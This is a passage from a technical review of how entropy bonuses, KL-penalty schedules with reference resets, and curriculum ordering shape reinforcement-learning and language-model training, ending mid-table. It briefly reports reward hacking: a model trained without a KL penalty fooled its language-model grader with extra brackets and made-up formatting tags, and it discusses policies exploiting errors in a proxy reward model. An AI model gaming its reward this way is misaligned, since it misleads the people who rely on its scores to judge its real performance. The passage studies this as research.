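Jhaveri and colleagues compared the methods on a problem with three states, two actions and a discount of 0.9. In one state, both actions were optimal. Ordinary annealing collapsed onto one of them, while decoupled annealing kept both at 50%. In exact arithmetic, the collapse cannot be total. With two actions per state, discounted future entropy is at most 9 log 2, so the odds favoring one action are at most 2⁹, or 512 to 1. An agent following such a policy would still appear to firmly prefer one of two actions that are equally good under its reward.

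The choice among optimal policies can also affect risk. In another example from the same paper, one action always returns 2 and another returns 0 or 4 with equal probability. Their average returns are equal, so any mixture of the two can be optimal. Ordinary annealing reached different distributions of returns in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, because dividing by a tiny temperature magnifies rounding errors in the values. Decoupling was more stable, but rounding errors could still affect it.

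Exact ties are rare in tasks with finely graded rewards, and near-ties behave differently. If the good action in C earns 1.01 instead of 1, the policy still goes to B 61% of the time at a temperature of 0.05. As the temperature falls, the preference reverses at about 0.014, and at 0.001 the policy goes to B only 0.02% of the time. A schedule that stops early can leave a preference that a longer schedule would have removed.

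### The same preference without a bonus

A 65% preference for B does not prove that a run used an entropy bonus, because Müller and Cayci show that natural policy gradient makes the same selection on the plain reward. This common family of methods measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, rather than the parameters. With idealised, infinitely small steps, the log-odds between two actions grow at a rate equal to their current difference in value. For actions worth 1.0 and 0.9, the odds after time t are e^(0.1t), the same as the softmax odds at a temperature of 1/t. Müller and Cayci prove that this match holds in all finite discounted problems if training starts from the reference policy.

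The example with B and C shows where the preference comes from. At the start, the policy chooses at random in C and earns only 0.5 there on average, compared with 1 in B. Training therefore pushes the choice at A towards B. As the policy learns to act correctly in C, the push fades, but nothing reverses it. After time t the policy picks the good action in C with probability 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so the total push on the log-odds is

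$$\int_0^\infty 0.9\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}\right)dt \;=\; 0.9 \log 2$$

The odds are again 2^0.9. The finished policy favours B because it made mistakes in C early in training, even though it no longer makes them. No coefficient changed during the run, so a lasting preference like this can arise without a scheduled objective.

### An agent that could not get unstuck

Removing all the randomness can do harm in a real task. In *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020) trained a network to climb a video-game tower whose floors get harder. They lowered the weight on the entropy bonus linearly from 0.01 to zero over 50,000 updates. The finished agent sometimes got stuck on the corner of a door and kept walking forward indefinitely. In one of 15 test episodes in a familiar visual style, it never left the bottom floor.

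Pleines and colleagues suggest that decaying the bonus may have made the policy too deterministic. The agent saw only the current image and the two before it, so once it stopped moving, it received nearly the same input at every step. An agent in that position that chooses to walk forward with probability 90% tries something else after about ten decisions on average, but at 99.99% it takes about 10,000. The learning rate and the limit on the size of each policy update also fell to zero on the same schedule, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

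The timing of the decay may also have caused trouble. The agent began to solve a puzzle that required two precise jumps only after about 20,000 updates, when the bonus's weight had already fallen by 40%. A fixed schedule lowers the bonus regardless of when new problems appear. Pleines and colleagues recommend setting a lower limit on the coefficients or adapting them to the agent's progress, as automatic temperature tuning does for the entropy bonus.

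### Entropy curves in language models

For language models with right-or-wrong rewards, exact ties are normal because every policy that always answers correctly is optimal. In theory, a vanishing entropy bonus would favour a policy that spreads its probability widely over all correct texts, including the vast number that contain nonsense followed by the right answer. That policy would be undesirable, but in practice training usually produces the opposite problem, a policy that concentrates its probability on very few texts.

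*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this concentration, known as entropy collapse, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with GRPO. The average entropy per token started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon approached zero. The training included no entropy bonus, so reward training alone caused the fall.

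Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, explain why GRPO tends to lower entropy. Reinforcing an answer to which the model already assigns high probability lowers entropy, and discouraging such an answer raises it. GRPO's scores average to zero within each group, but the model tends to assign higher probability to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, so the updates that lower entropy outweigh those that raise it.

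A constant entropy bonus is a crude way to maintain entropy. Xu and colleagues found that with a bonus weight of 0.01, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps and the answers became much longer. The run averaged 47.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for standard GRPO and 50.1% for a version that made only one update per batch of answers.

Xu and colleagues' own method adds no bonus. It estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then strengthens one group of updates and weakens the other until their effects cancel. If some updates in a batch would lower entropy by 3 units and the rest would raise it by 1, the method multiplies the first group by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so each changes entropy by 1.5 units. The method averaged 52.4% across the benchmarks. Xu and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on those same benchmarks,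 which probably inflates all the figures somewhat.

Li and colleagues go further and design the entropy curve itself, much like a learning-rate schedule. Their method, Entrocraft, sets a target range for the entropy at each point in training. When entropy falls below the range, it discards the answers that scored above their group's average and trains only on the rest. When entropy rises above the range, it discards the answers that scored below average. A step that uses only the worse answers no longer follows the gradient of average reward. The schedule therefore changes what the run optimises through its data, even though the formula stays the same and Li and colleagues describe the objective as unchanged.

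One experiment compared three entropy schedules on a 4-billion-parameter model. One schedule held entropy at 0.5, and the other two lowered the target range from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, either linearly or along a cosine. Training with the fixed target became unstable after 200,000 samples. By then the model made few mistakes, so the steps meant to raise entropy relied on very few wrong answers. With both falling schedules, the model kept improving past 400,000 samples, and the linear one did slightly better.

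On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the model with the linear schedule averaged 16.2% after 400,000 samples, compared with 9.4% for plain GRPO. On the easier MATH-500, the figures were 79.9% and 76.6%. In shorter runs on 100,000 samples, the average over three benchmarks was 53.5% with Entrocraft, 47.2% with plain GRPO and 47.0% with GRPO plus an entropy bonus.

These results support Entrocraft as a training method more strongly than they support a falling entropy target. The only fixed target in the comparison was 0.5, far above where the other two runs ended. A run held at 0.15 throughout would have shown whether the decline itself helped or only the lower final level. The instability at 0.5 came from the way Entrocraft raises entropy, so another method might not have this problem.

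Evidence also suggests that the level of entropy is a poor guide to performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six different objectives and found no consistent relation between total entropy and accuracy. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training, but the 3 and 7 billion parameter models trained with it still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH-500, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. The smaller model with the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks had one of the lowest final entropies.

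The reason is that total entropy combines several kinds of uncertainty. Let Y be the model's full answer, R whether it is correct, and p₊ and p₋ the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer. Then

$$H(Y) = H(R) + p_+\,H(Y \mid \text{correct}) + p_-\,H(Y \mid \text{wrong})$$

Suppose a model is right half the time, and spreads its correct answers evenly over 4 solutions and its wrong ones over 16. Its entropy is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 bits. If training eliminates the errors and keeps all four solutions, entropy falls to 2 bits. Entropy also falls to 2 bits if training leaves the model right half the time, with one correct solution and four equally likely wrong ones. Entropy alone therefore doesn't show whether training made the model more accurate or only narrowed its range of answers.

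Li and colleagues varied the curve within one method, while Yu and colleagues compared methods that remove different kinds of uncertainty, so their results do not contradict each other. But the results of Yu and colleagues mean that a schedule for total entropy does not determine which answers the model gives up. To estimate this, they sorted correct answers by strategy. Models trained with GTPO retained the least variety, with 84% and 86% of the effective number of strategies they had before training.

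The loss hardly showed in GTPO's accuracy with one answer per question, but it did show with 64 attempts per question. The share of MATH-500 problems with at least one correct attempt fell from 92.8% before training to 85.6% for the smaller model, and from 94.8% to 89.6% for the larger one. Across methods, models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems in 64 attempts. This pattern is only suggestive, because it rests on five or six methods at each size, one random seed and one family of models.

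## Does the history of a KL penalty matter?

An entropy bonus always pulls towards equal probabilities, so only its weight can change. A KL penalty has both a weight, β, and a reference policy, and either can change during a run. The best policy depends only on the current β if the reference stays fixed, but if the reference moves, the effects of successive rounds add up. In theory, a moving reference can lead to the same best policy as a fixed reference with a smaller β, but in experiments the two have produced policies of clearly different quality.

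### Why training charges for distance

Developers often cannot write down the reward they want. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual substitute. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty that anchors it to a reference model. The reward model only approximates human judgement. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the penalty keeps the scores accurate by keeping the policy close to the initial model, whose answers the reward model learned from. But the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn.

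The penalty can also stabilise training. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, found that they needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a language model's parameters. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that without a penalty, GRPO's error rose during training on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. The penalty in that experiment measured distance from the policy that had generated the current batch of answers, so it limited the size of each change to the policy but not how far the policy moved over the whole run.

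Apart from using a controller that holds the distance at a target, developers relax the penalty by shrinking β, replacing the reference with a more recent policy, or dropping the penalty altogether. Developers often drop it when a program can check the answers. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, projects such as DAPO, Dr. GRPO and MiMo did well without the penalty, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large gains. The developers of Skywork-OR1 tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model. It held the policy so close to the reference that scores on a mathematics competition levelled off.

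Dropping the penalty is riskier when the reward is easy to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When a program checked the answers, the model reached 72.9% accuracy without a penalty and 72.4% with one. When a second language model graded the answers, accuracy was 1.9% without a penalty and 55.5% with one. In similar runs on a smaller model, the model trained without a penalty learned to fool the grader with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags.

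### The best policy, with and without resets

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward r minus β times the divergence from the reference. The same algebra as for the entropy bonus turns this into

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_\beta(a) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

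We can check this by taking logarithms in the second line, which gives r = β log(π_β/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective cancels π_ref, so the best policy is π_β, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β).

Now suppose that training reaches this optimum, the engineer makes the resulting policy the new reference, and training continues with the same β. Each such reset multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) once more. With π₀ as the original reference, the best policy after i rounds is

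$$\pi_i(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,\big(e^{r(a)/\beta}\big)^{i} \;=\; \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/(\beta/i)}$$

This is also the best policy for a single round with a penalty of β/i. In the earlier example with two actions worth 1 and 0, the reference policy picks the better one 1% of the time. At β = 1, the first round raises this to 2.7%, the second to 6.9% and the tenth to 99.6%. A single round at β = 0.1 also gives 99.6%. If β differs between rounds, the values of 1/β add up, so the order of the rounds doesn't matter. With enough rounds the effective penalty approaches zero, as an entropy bonus does when it is annealed to zero.

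The objective can therefore change a lot while β stays constant. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 26 rounds at β = 0.001, with the reference model reset every 400 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. If every round had converged, the last one would have had the same best policy as a single round with β at about 0.00004.

The match extends beyond the best policy. If all earlier rounds have converged, the objective in round i is

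$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{i-1}) = i\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tfrac{\beta}{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)\right) + \text{constant}$$

The run with resets then has the same objective as a run with penalty β/i and the original reference, except that its gradient is i times as large. Changing the learning rate could cancel that factor. If the two runs still end differently, the cause must be something the derivation leaves out, such as unfinished rounds, noise, or the way the program computes the penalty.

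### Testing the equivalence

Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence on a task where they could measure the true reward. Language models summarised Reddit posts, and an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for human judgement. The researchers trained a second reward model on about 278,000 pairs of summaries labelled by the gold model, then trained the policy on the second model's scores. Finally, they used the gold model to compare the trained policy's summaries with human-written ones. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the policy won.

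They tuned β separately for runs with and without resets. Resets normally came every 200 steps.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models by 8 to 16 points. The fourth, which already had the highest win rate, gained nothing.

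The table does not show whether the moving reference helped or only the weaker penalty it implies, so Ackermann and colleagues ran two further comparisons on Pythia 1B. They first trained with a range of fixed values of β, and none matched the resets. They then kept the original reference but lowered the penalty to β/i in round i, which gives each round the same best policy as resets would. This schedule clearly improved on a fixed β but still fell short of the resets. The second comparison isolates the effect of the moving reference because both runs relax the penalty at matching times.

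The gap appeared mainly in the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues compared a run with β = 0.06 and no resets to a run with β = 0.3 and resets, expecting the two to match after about 1,200 steps. By then the two policies scored similarly on the reward model used in training, but the gold model rated the policy trained with resets considerably higher. Two policies can score equally well on a proxy even though one exploits more of the proxy's errors.

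The advantage of resets did not carry over reliably to AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. A commercial model, GPT-4.1-Nano, supplied both the preferences for training and the final judgements. With resets, the win rate was 17.4% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 16.9% with a fixed reference. For the 3-billion-parameter model it was lower, at 49.2% against 52.8%. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

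| 1.5B model on AlpacaFarm | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| With resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |

The shorter schedule may have contributed. The smallest and largest models trained for at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual spacing. The summarisation results show that two histories with the same theoretical optimum can end differently, but they do not show that resets are generally better.

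### Flat peaks and accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work by leading training to flatter peaks of the reward, where small changes to the parameters barely change the score. They argue that gradient descent tends to drift towards these peaks after the reward has stopped rising. A reset then lets the policy start improving again from one of them.

Flatness could matter because a reward model's errors often look like sharp peaks. Suppose two answers are nearly the same, so that their true rewards differ by at most k, but the reward model's scores differ by more than K, which is larger than k. Some of the difference in scores must be an error. If the policy produces such pairs with probability P, the reward model's loss on the policy's answers exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

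$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(k)\big)^2 P, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With K = 2, k = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013. A policy on a flat peak produces fewer of these pairs, which lowers this bound.

Measurements during the summarisation runs fit the explanation. After each reset, the size of the gradient jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the reward model's loss and the sharpness of the peak fell too. Longer rounds generally gave better results, up to 400 steps, the longest that Ackermann and colleagues tried.

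They also tested flatness more directly, by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient. On AlpacaFarm, this gave win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for the three model sizes, higher than with either a fixed reference or resets. This is good evidence that penalising large gradients helps, but weaker evidence that resets work in the same way, because a reset changes several things at once.

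The mathematical argument also has gaps. It assumes that actions vary continuously, with random noise of a fixed size, whereas a language model picks discrete tokens. It needs a measure of distance between answers, which is hard to define for text. It also covers only sharp errors, so the policy can still settle on a flat but wrong peak if the reward model overrates a broad class of answers. In the three AlpacaFarm repetitions, resets beat the fixed reference only with the most accurate reward model. This counts against the argument, because a method that protects against a reward model's errors should help most when the errors are large, but three runs are too few to be conclusive.

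The way programs compute the penalty may also explain part of the difference. They usually estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. Zhang and Ba point out that GRPO's usual estimator is correct on average, but its gradient is that of the opposite divergence, which measures how far the reference is from the policy. For that divergence, resets are not equivalent to a smaller β. In the two-action example, two rounds at β = 1 raise the probability of the better action from 1% to 10% and then to 32%, while a single round at β = 0.5 raises it to 51%. Ackermann and colleagues used the standard estimator from a public software library, so their resets and their β/i schedule may not have had the same best policy in practice.

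### A reference that follows the policy

Instead of replacing the reference every few hundred steps, Zhang and Ba let it follow the policy continuously. Its parameters are a moving average of the policy's:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-m)\,\theta$$

A value of m close to 1 makes the reference slow to follow. Consider one direction in parameter space, where the reward has a constant slope g and the penalty has curvature F. With a learning rate λ, Zhang and Ba's equations imply that the policy's lead over the reference settles at

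$$\delta = \frac{\lambda g}{1 - m + \lambda\beta F}$$

The policy then keeps moving at a constant fraction of its unpenalised speed:

$$\frac{1-m}{1-m+\lambda\beta F}$$

With m = 0.99 and λβF = 0.01, this fraction is one half. With m = 1 the reference never moves, the fraction is zero, and the policy stops where the penalty balances the reward. A moving reference slows the policy but does not limit how far it can go. When the slope of the reward vanishes, the moving reference catches up and the penalty no longer pulls on the policy. If λβF exceeds 1 + m in any direction, the lead is unstable and oscillates with growing amplitude.

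Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 31.2% with a fixed reference and 34.8% with a moving one. On mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 50.8% to 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Their main results do not include a fixed reference with a smaller β, so the gain could come from the weaker overall constraint rather than from moving the reference.

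The choice of estimator had a larger effect than the choice of reference. In the search experiment, estimating the divergence more precisely and reversing its direction raised accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3%. WARP, an earlier method, also used a moving reference, but it penalized each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, and it reached only 10.6%.

### Schedules in reasoning models

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the longest documented use of resets, in which eight successive runs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. The engineers kept a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001) because they thought the advice to drop it applied mainly to untuned base models, and theirs could already reason coherently. They noticed that as the policy moved away from the reference, the penalty could come to dominate the loss and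 leave little room for improvement, so they reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped rising.

The second run comes closest to a test. The first had ended with unstable training and falling scores, but scores rose again after the engineers did a reset and resumed with the same setup. However, each reset also cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients, which could have restored stability by itself. Later runs also changed other things, including the training data, the reward, the number of answers per question and the maximum answer length. The final model gained an average of 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles over its starting point. These gains show that training with resets can keep improving a model for a long time, but not how much the resets contributed.

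Jung (2026), in *DROPOUT-GRPO*, lowered β in proportion to the learning rate and reset the reference every 500 steps. Jung argues that with a constant β, the pull toward the reference eventually cancels the push from the reward, and the policy stops moving. Lowering β moves this balance point away from the reference, which lowering the learning rate alone would not do. Jung did not test either change separately.

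*KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has a better-controlled comparison, although its penalty pulls a 1.5-billion-parameter student towards a stronger 7-billion-parameter teacher, not back towards the student's own starting point. They lowered β linearly from 0.005 to 0.001 over 80 steps, and also trained with β constant at 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005. The falling schedule did best overall. With the highest constant value, answers became too long, and with the lowest, the student made too little use of the teacher.

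One of the constant values equals the schedule's final value, so two of these runs ended on the same loss after different histories. Comparing them isolates the effect of the earlier, stronger penalty, at least for this length of training. The schedule's measured advantage was small, with the student averaging 57.2% over six mathematics benchmarks with the falling β and 56.8% with the default constant penalty. Training on the reward without a teacher gave 54.6%.

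Kakkar and colleagues ran a similar comparison for their database-query system, on a smaller model than the one they finally used. They compared a run with no penalty to one with their stepped schedule, which lowered β at step 40 and removed the penalty at step 80, so both runs finished on the same unpenalised loss. The run with the early penalty ended 2.09 percentage points more accurate with one answer per question, and 1.96 points more accurate with a majority vote over 16 answers.

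Entropy started at 0.40 in both runs and fell to 0.10 without the penalty and 0.20 with it. The unpenalised run lost most of its entropy within 40 steps and its accuracy stalled, while the penalised run kept improving past step 100. The early penalty therefore still had an effect after it was removed, though longer training might have erased it. Kakkar and colleagues did not include a run with a constant positive β, so their result supports using a penalty early in training but does not show that removing it later helped.

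## Does the order of a curriculum matter?

A curriculum leaves the loss on each example alone and changes how much each example counts. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and wᵢ is that example's share of the training batches at step t, the run's loss is

$$L_t(\theta) = \sum_i w_i(t)\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

An easy-to-hard curriculum starts with most of the weight on easy examples and shifts it to hard ones, which can move the minimum of the weighted loss. For example, if two examples have losses ½x² and ½(x − 1)², and w₂ is the second example's share of the weight, the minimum is at x = w₂. It moves from 0 to 1 as the weight shifts from the first example to the second. But if one set of parameters fits every example perfectly, it is a minimum for every mixture, and the curriculum changes only the slopes around it.

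The modern form of the idea comes from *Curriculum Learning* (2009), by Bengio, Louradour, Collobert and Weston, who designed a separate curriculum by hand for each task. They reported that easy-to-hard training worked better than ordinary training. Later experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because a curriculum usually changes several things at once.

### Three predictions

If only the final mixture matters, runs that end with the same mixture should reach the same result. If only total exposure matters, shuffling the same examples into a random order should change nothing. If order itself matters, runs can differ even when they have the same final mixture and the same total exposure.

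The two-example loss shows when the simpler predictions hold. Call the examples A and B, and start gradient descent at x = 0 with a learning rate of 0.01. The run takes k steps on A and k on B, in either order, or 2k steps on an equal mixture:

| Steps per example, k | A then B | B then A | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
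| 500 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The result depends almost entirely on total exposure in a short run and on the last block in a long run. At 100 steps, neither one predicts the result accurately.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives the general formula for one step on each of two datasets:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B) + O(\eta^3)$$

Here η is the learning rate, and g and H are the gradient and matrix of second derivatives of a dataset's loss at the starting point. Each step moves the parameters by an amount proportional to η, but swapping the steps changes the result only by an amount proportional to η². Sweeney used the formula to predict which order of two datasets would give a language model the lower loss on a third. In instruction tuning, the predictions were right 98.1% of the time after one step per dataset and 73.1% after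 20, compared with 50% for guessing.

The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most language-model runs use optimisers that keep a running average of past gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) identifies this memory as a larger source of order effects. Suppose each step also applies a fraction m of the previous step's gradient. The order A, B then gives g_A a weight of 1 + m and g_B a weight of 1, while the order B, A swaps these weights. The results differ by ηm(g_B − g_A), which is proportional to η itself.

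### Why easy examples can speed up learning

*Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* (Weinshall and Amir, 2018) defines an example's difficulty as the loss that the best possible solution has on it. A difficult example is therefore one that even that solution gets wrong, for instance because the label is noisy.

In the simplest version of their regression problem, the parameter is a distance λ from its best value, and the example's label is off by Ψ, upwards or downwards with equal probability. One step reduces the squared distance to the best value by an average of

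$$4\eta(1-\eta)\lambda^2 - 4\eta^2\Psi^2$$

With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, the reduction is 0.36 for a noiseless example, 0.32 at Ψ = 1 and zero at Ψ = 3. The label errors cancel on average, but they scatter the parameter, which makes the reduction smaller.

The loss under the current parameters has the opposite effect. Weinshall and Amir prove that, among examples of equal difficulty, those with a higher current loss give faster progress if the steps are small. The most useful example is one that the best solution gets right and the current one gets wrong. This helps explain why both easy-to-hard curricula and methods that seek out high-loss examples have had successes.

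These theorems concern the speed of training. They cover linear regression and a linear classifier, whose losses are convex, so training would reach the best solution even without a curriculum. Computing the difficulty score requires knowing that solution in advance, so in practice engineers estimate the score, for example with a stronger model.

### A model with a teacher and a student

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) calculates the effect of order in a model taken from the 2009 paper. A small teacher network labels each input as one of two classes, and a student network of the same size learns to reproduce the labels. The labels depend on only half of the input's components. The other half are zero in the easy examples and contain random noise in the hard ones. The student has to learn the right weights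 for the relevant components and learn to ignore the rest.

Let Q_r and Q_i be the squared sizes of the student's relevant and irrelevant weights, and Δ the variance of the noise. If the relevant weights already point in the right direction, the student's accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\sqrt{\frac{Q_r}{Q_r + \Delta\,Q_i}}$$

If the two sets of weights are equally large, the student labels every easy example correctly (Δ = 0) but only 75% of the hard ones (Δ = 1).

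In online learning, the student uses each example only once. A training step pushes each weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. On easy examples the irrelevant inputs are zero, so the data do not push the irrelevant weights, and they shrink through weight decay, which reduces all weights slightly at every step. Meanwhile, the student learns the relevant weights from clean examples. By the time the hard phase begins, the student makes smaller errors, so the noise disturbs its weights less. If the hard examples come first, the noise enters when the errors are largest.

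When Saglietti and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each order, easy-to-hard training always beat random order, though only modestly. Hard-to-easy training also beat random order in some cases, and it was the best of the three when there was little data and few easy examples. It could also be the best when the student started with large weights, which is a poor setting. This sensitivity may explain some of the conflicting advice about whether to start with easy or hard examples. In the online model, a curriculum mainly speeds up learning and has little effect on final performance.

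The gain vanishes when the student can store its examples and replay them until training converges. The loss in this version is convex, so the student ends at the minimum for the last mixture it trains on, the hard examples, regardless of the easy phase. The same was true of the single moving minimum earlier.

To preserve the effect of the easy phase, Saglietti and colleagues change the loss in the hard phase:

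$$L_{\text{hard}}(W) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|W - W_{\text{easy}}\|^2$$

W_easy is the student's weights at the end of the easy phase, and the new term pulls the student back towards them like a spring. If the hard-phase loss is ½w² and the easy phase ended at w = 1, the term moves the minimum from 0 to γ/(1 + γ), which is one third at γ = 0.5. The final loss now depends on the result of the easy phase, much as a KL penalty depends on earlier training once its reference policy has been reset.

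With the spring's strength tuned, easy-to-hard training was nearly always the most accurate, followed by hard-to-easy training and then by a single run on all the data. Since even hard-to-easy training beat the single run, part of the gain came from training in linked phases rather than from their order. The benefit also depended on the input having many irrelevant components. When the teacher used more than half of the input, splitting the data into phases could do harm.

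### Thousands of orderings

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test the effect of order. They ranked the training images by difficulty and enlarged the available set during each run according to one of 180 pacing functions. They tried each pacing function adding images easiest first, hardest first, and in random order. The random order shows how much of any benefit comes from the growing dataset alone.

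On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, the three orders did equally well in runs of the usual length. Many curricula beat the average ordinary run, but with 180 curricula tried, some would be expected to do so by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the curricula with the best of 180 groups of ordinary runs, and no curriculum was significantly better.

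Easiest-first training did help when the run was cut from 17,600 steps to 1,760, and it helped more at 352. At 352 steps, the random order also beat ordinary training, so some of the gain came from starting with a small dataset.

The curriculum helped by a large margin when between 20% and 80% of the labels were scrambled. But at 20% and 60% noise, the best pacing functions left out the mislabelled images for the whole run, so the benefit came from choosing better data and is little evidence about the effect of order. More generally, images introduced earlier in this design also appear more often, so order and total exposure change together.

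### Matching total exposure

In *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026) sort each task's examples into levels of difficulty and describe a curriculum as a path from a mostly easy mixture to a mostly hard one. If there were three levels and the path ran from all easy to all hard, simply blending the two mixtures would make the midpoint half easy and half hard. Their main method instead uses optimal transport, which moves probability between neighbouring levels, so the midpoint consists of medium examples.

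For each path they built a control that samples from one fixed mixture throughout training and gives every level the same total share as the path does. They also ran each path backwards, which preserves the totals too. The experiments covered 33 ways of varying difficulty across 12 synthetic tasks, such as reversing sequences and matching brackets. With three training lengths, this gave 99 conditions, each run with ten random seeds. Most of the networks were small and started from random parameters.

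Easy-to-hard training beat the reverse order on the hardest level in 92 of the 99 conditions. It also did better there than the exposure-matched control, so total exposure cannot explain the whole effect. The comparison with ordinary uniform sampling, which does not match exposure, shows where the gains went:

| Training length | Overall accuracy: uniform | Overall: easy to hard | Hardest level: uniform | Hardest: easy to hard |
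|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 56.6% | 56.6% | 39.9% | 46.3% |
| Medium | 79.2% | 79.7% | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| Long | 92.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% | 89.7% |

The curriculum improved accuracy on hard examples partly at the expense of easy ones, and overall accuracy barely changed.

Even in the exposure-matched comparison, the forward path ends on a hard-heavy mixture and the backward path on an easy-heavy one, so the last mixture alone could give the forward run an advantage on hard examples. Another of their experiments rules this out as the full explanation. A network trained in three stages, starting on one difficulty level and ending on a harder target level, with a second stage of fixed length. Final accuracy on the target averaged 23.5% when the second stage stayed on the first level and 25.3% when it used the level in between. The last stage and the total number of steps were the same in both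 cases, so the earlier training also mattered, although the difference was small.

The earlier stage can help by giving the network a head start, by making it learn faster afterwards, or both. Shin and Alvarez-Melis estimated the two effects by comparing training on an easier level and then the target with training on the target alone. For the hardest targets, the fitted curves imply that a network given a full-length easier stage needs only about 24% of the target stage to reach the accuracy that a network trained on the target alone reaches at the end of it. Most of that reduction comes from faster learning. The 24% does not include the steps spent on the easier level.

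### Pretrained language models

Order matters less when a network has had more pretraining. Shin and Alvarez-Melis repeated their synthetic experiments after pretraining a network on a mixture of the tasks. As they increased the pretraining fivefold, the advantage of easy-to-hard training over the exposure-matched control fell from 3.9 points to 0.2, and its advantage over the reverse order fell from 13.5 to 2.3. When they fine-tuned three language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on science and reasoning questions, easy-to-hard training never had the highest average on hard questions, and uniform sampling was the best method overall.

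*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect of data order also shrinks with model size during pretraining. Pythia models went through the same phases of learning under random order and three linguistic curricula. In the smaller models, random order gave noisier gradients and less stability late in training, but these differences narrowed at larger scales. Sorting the text by difficulty also sorted it partly by source, so the runs do not isolate the effect of difficulty.

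Mathematical fine-tuning has produced larger effects. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, trained three models on the same 20,000 problems in different orders, using several measures of difficulty. Reordering a fixed dataset keeps total exposure equal. When they ranked problems by the number of reasoning steps, accuracy on GSM8K and on the harder MATH collection was:

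| Model | Test | Shuffled | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
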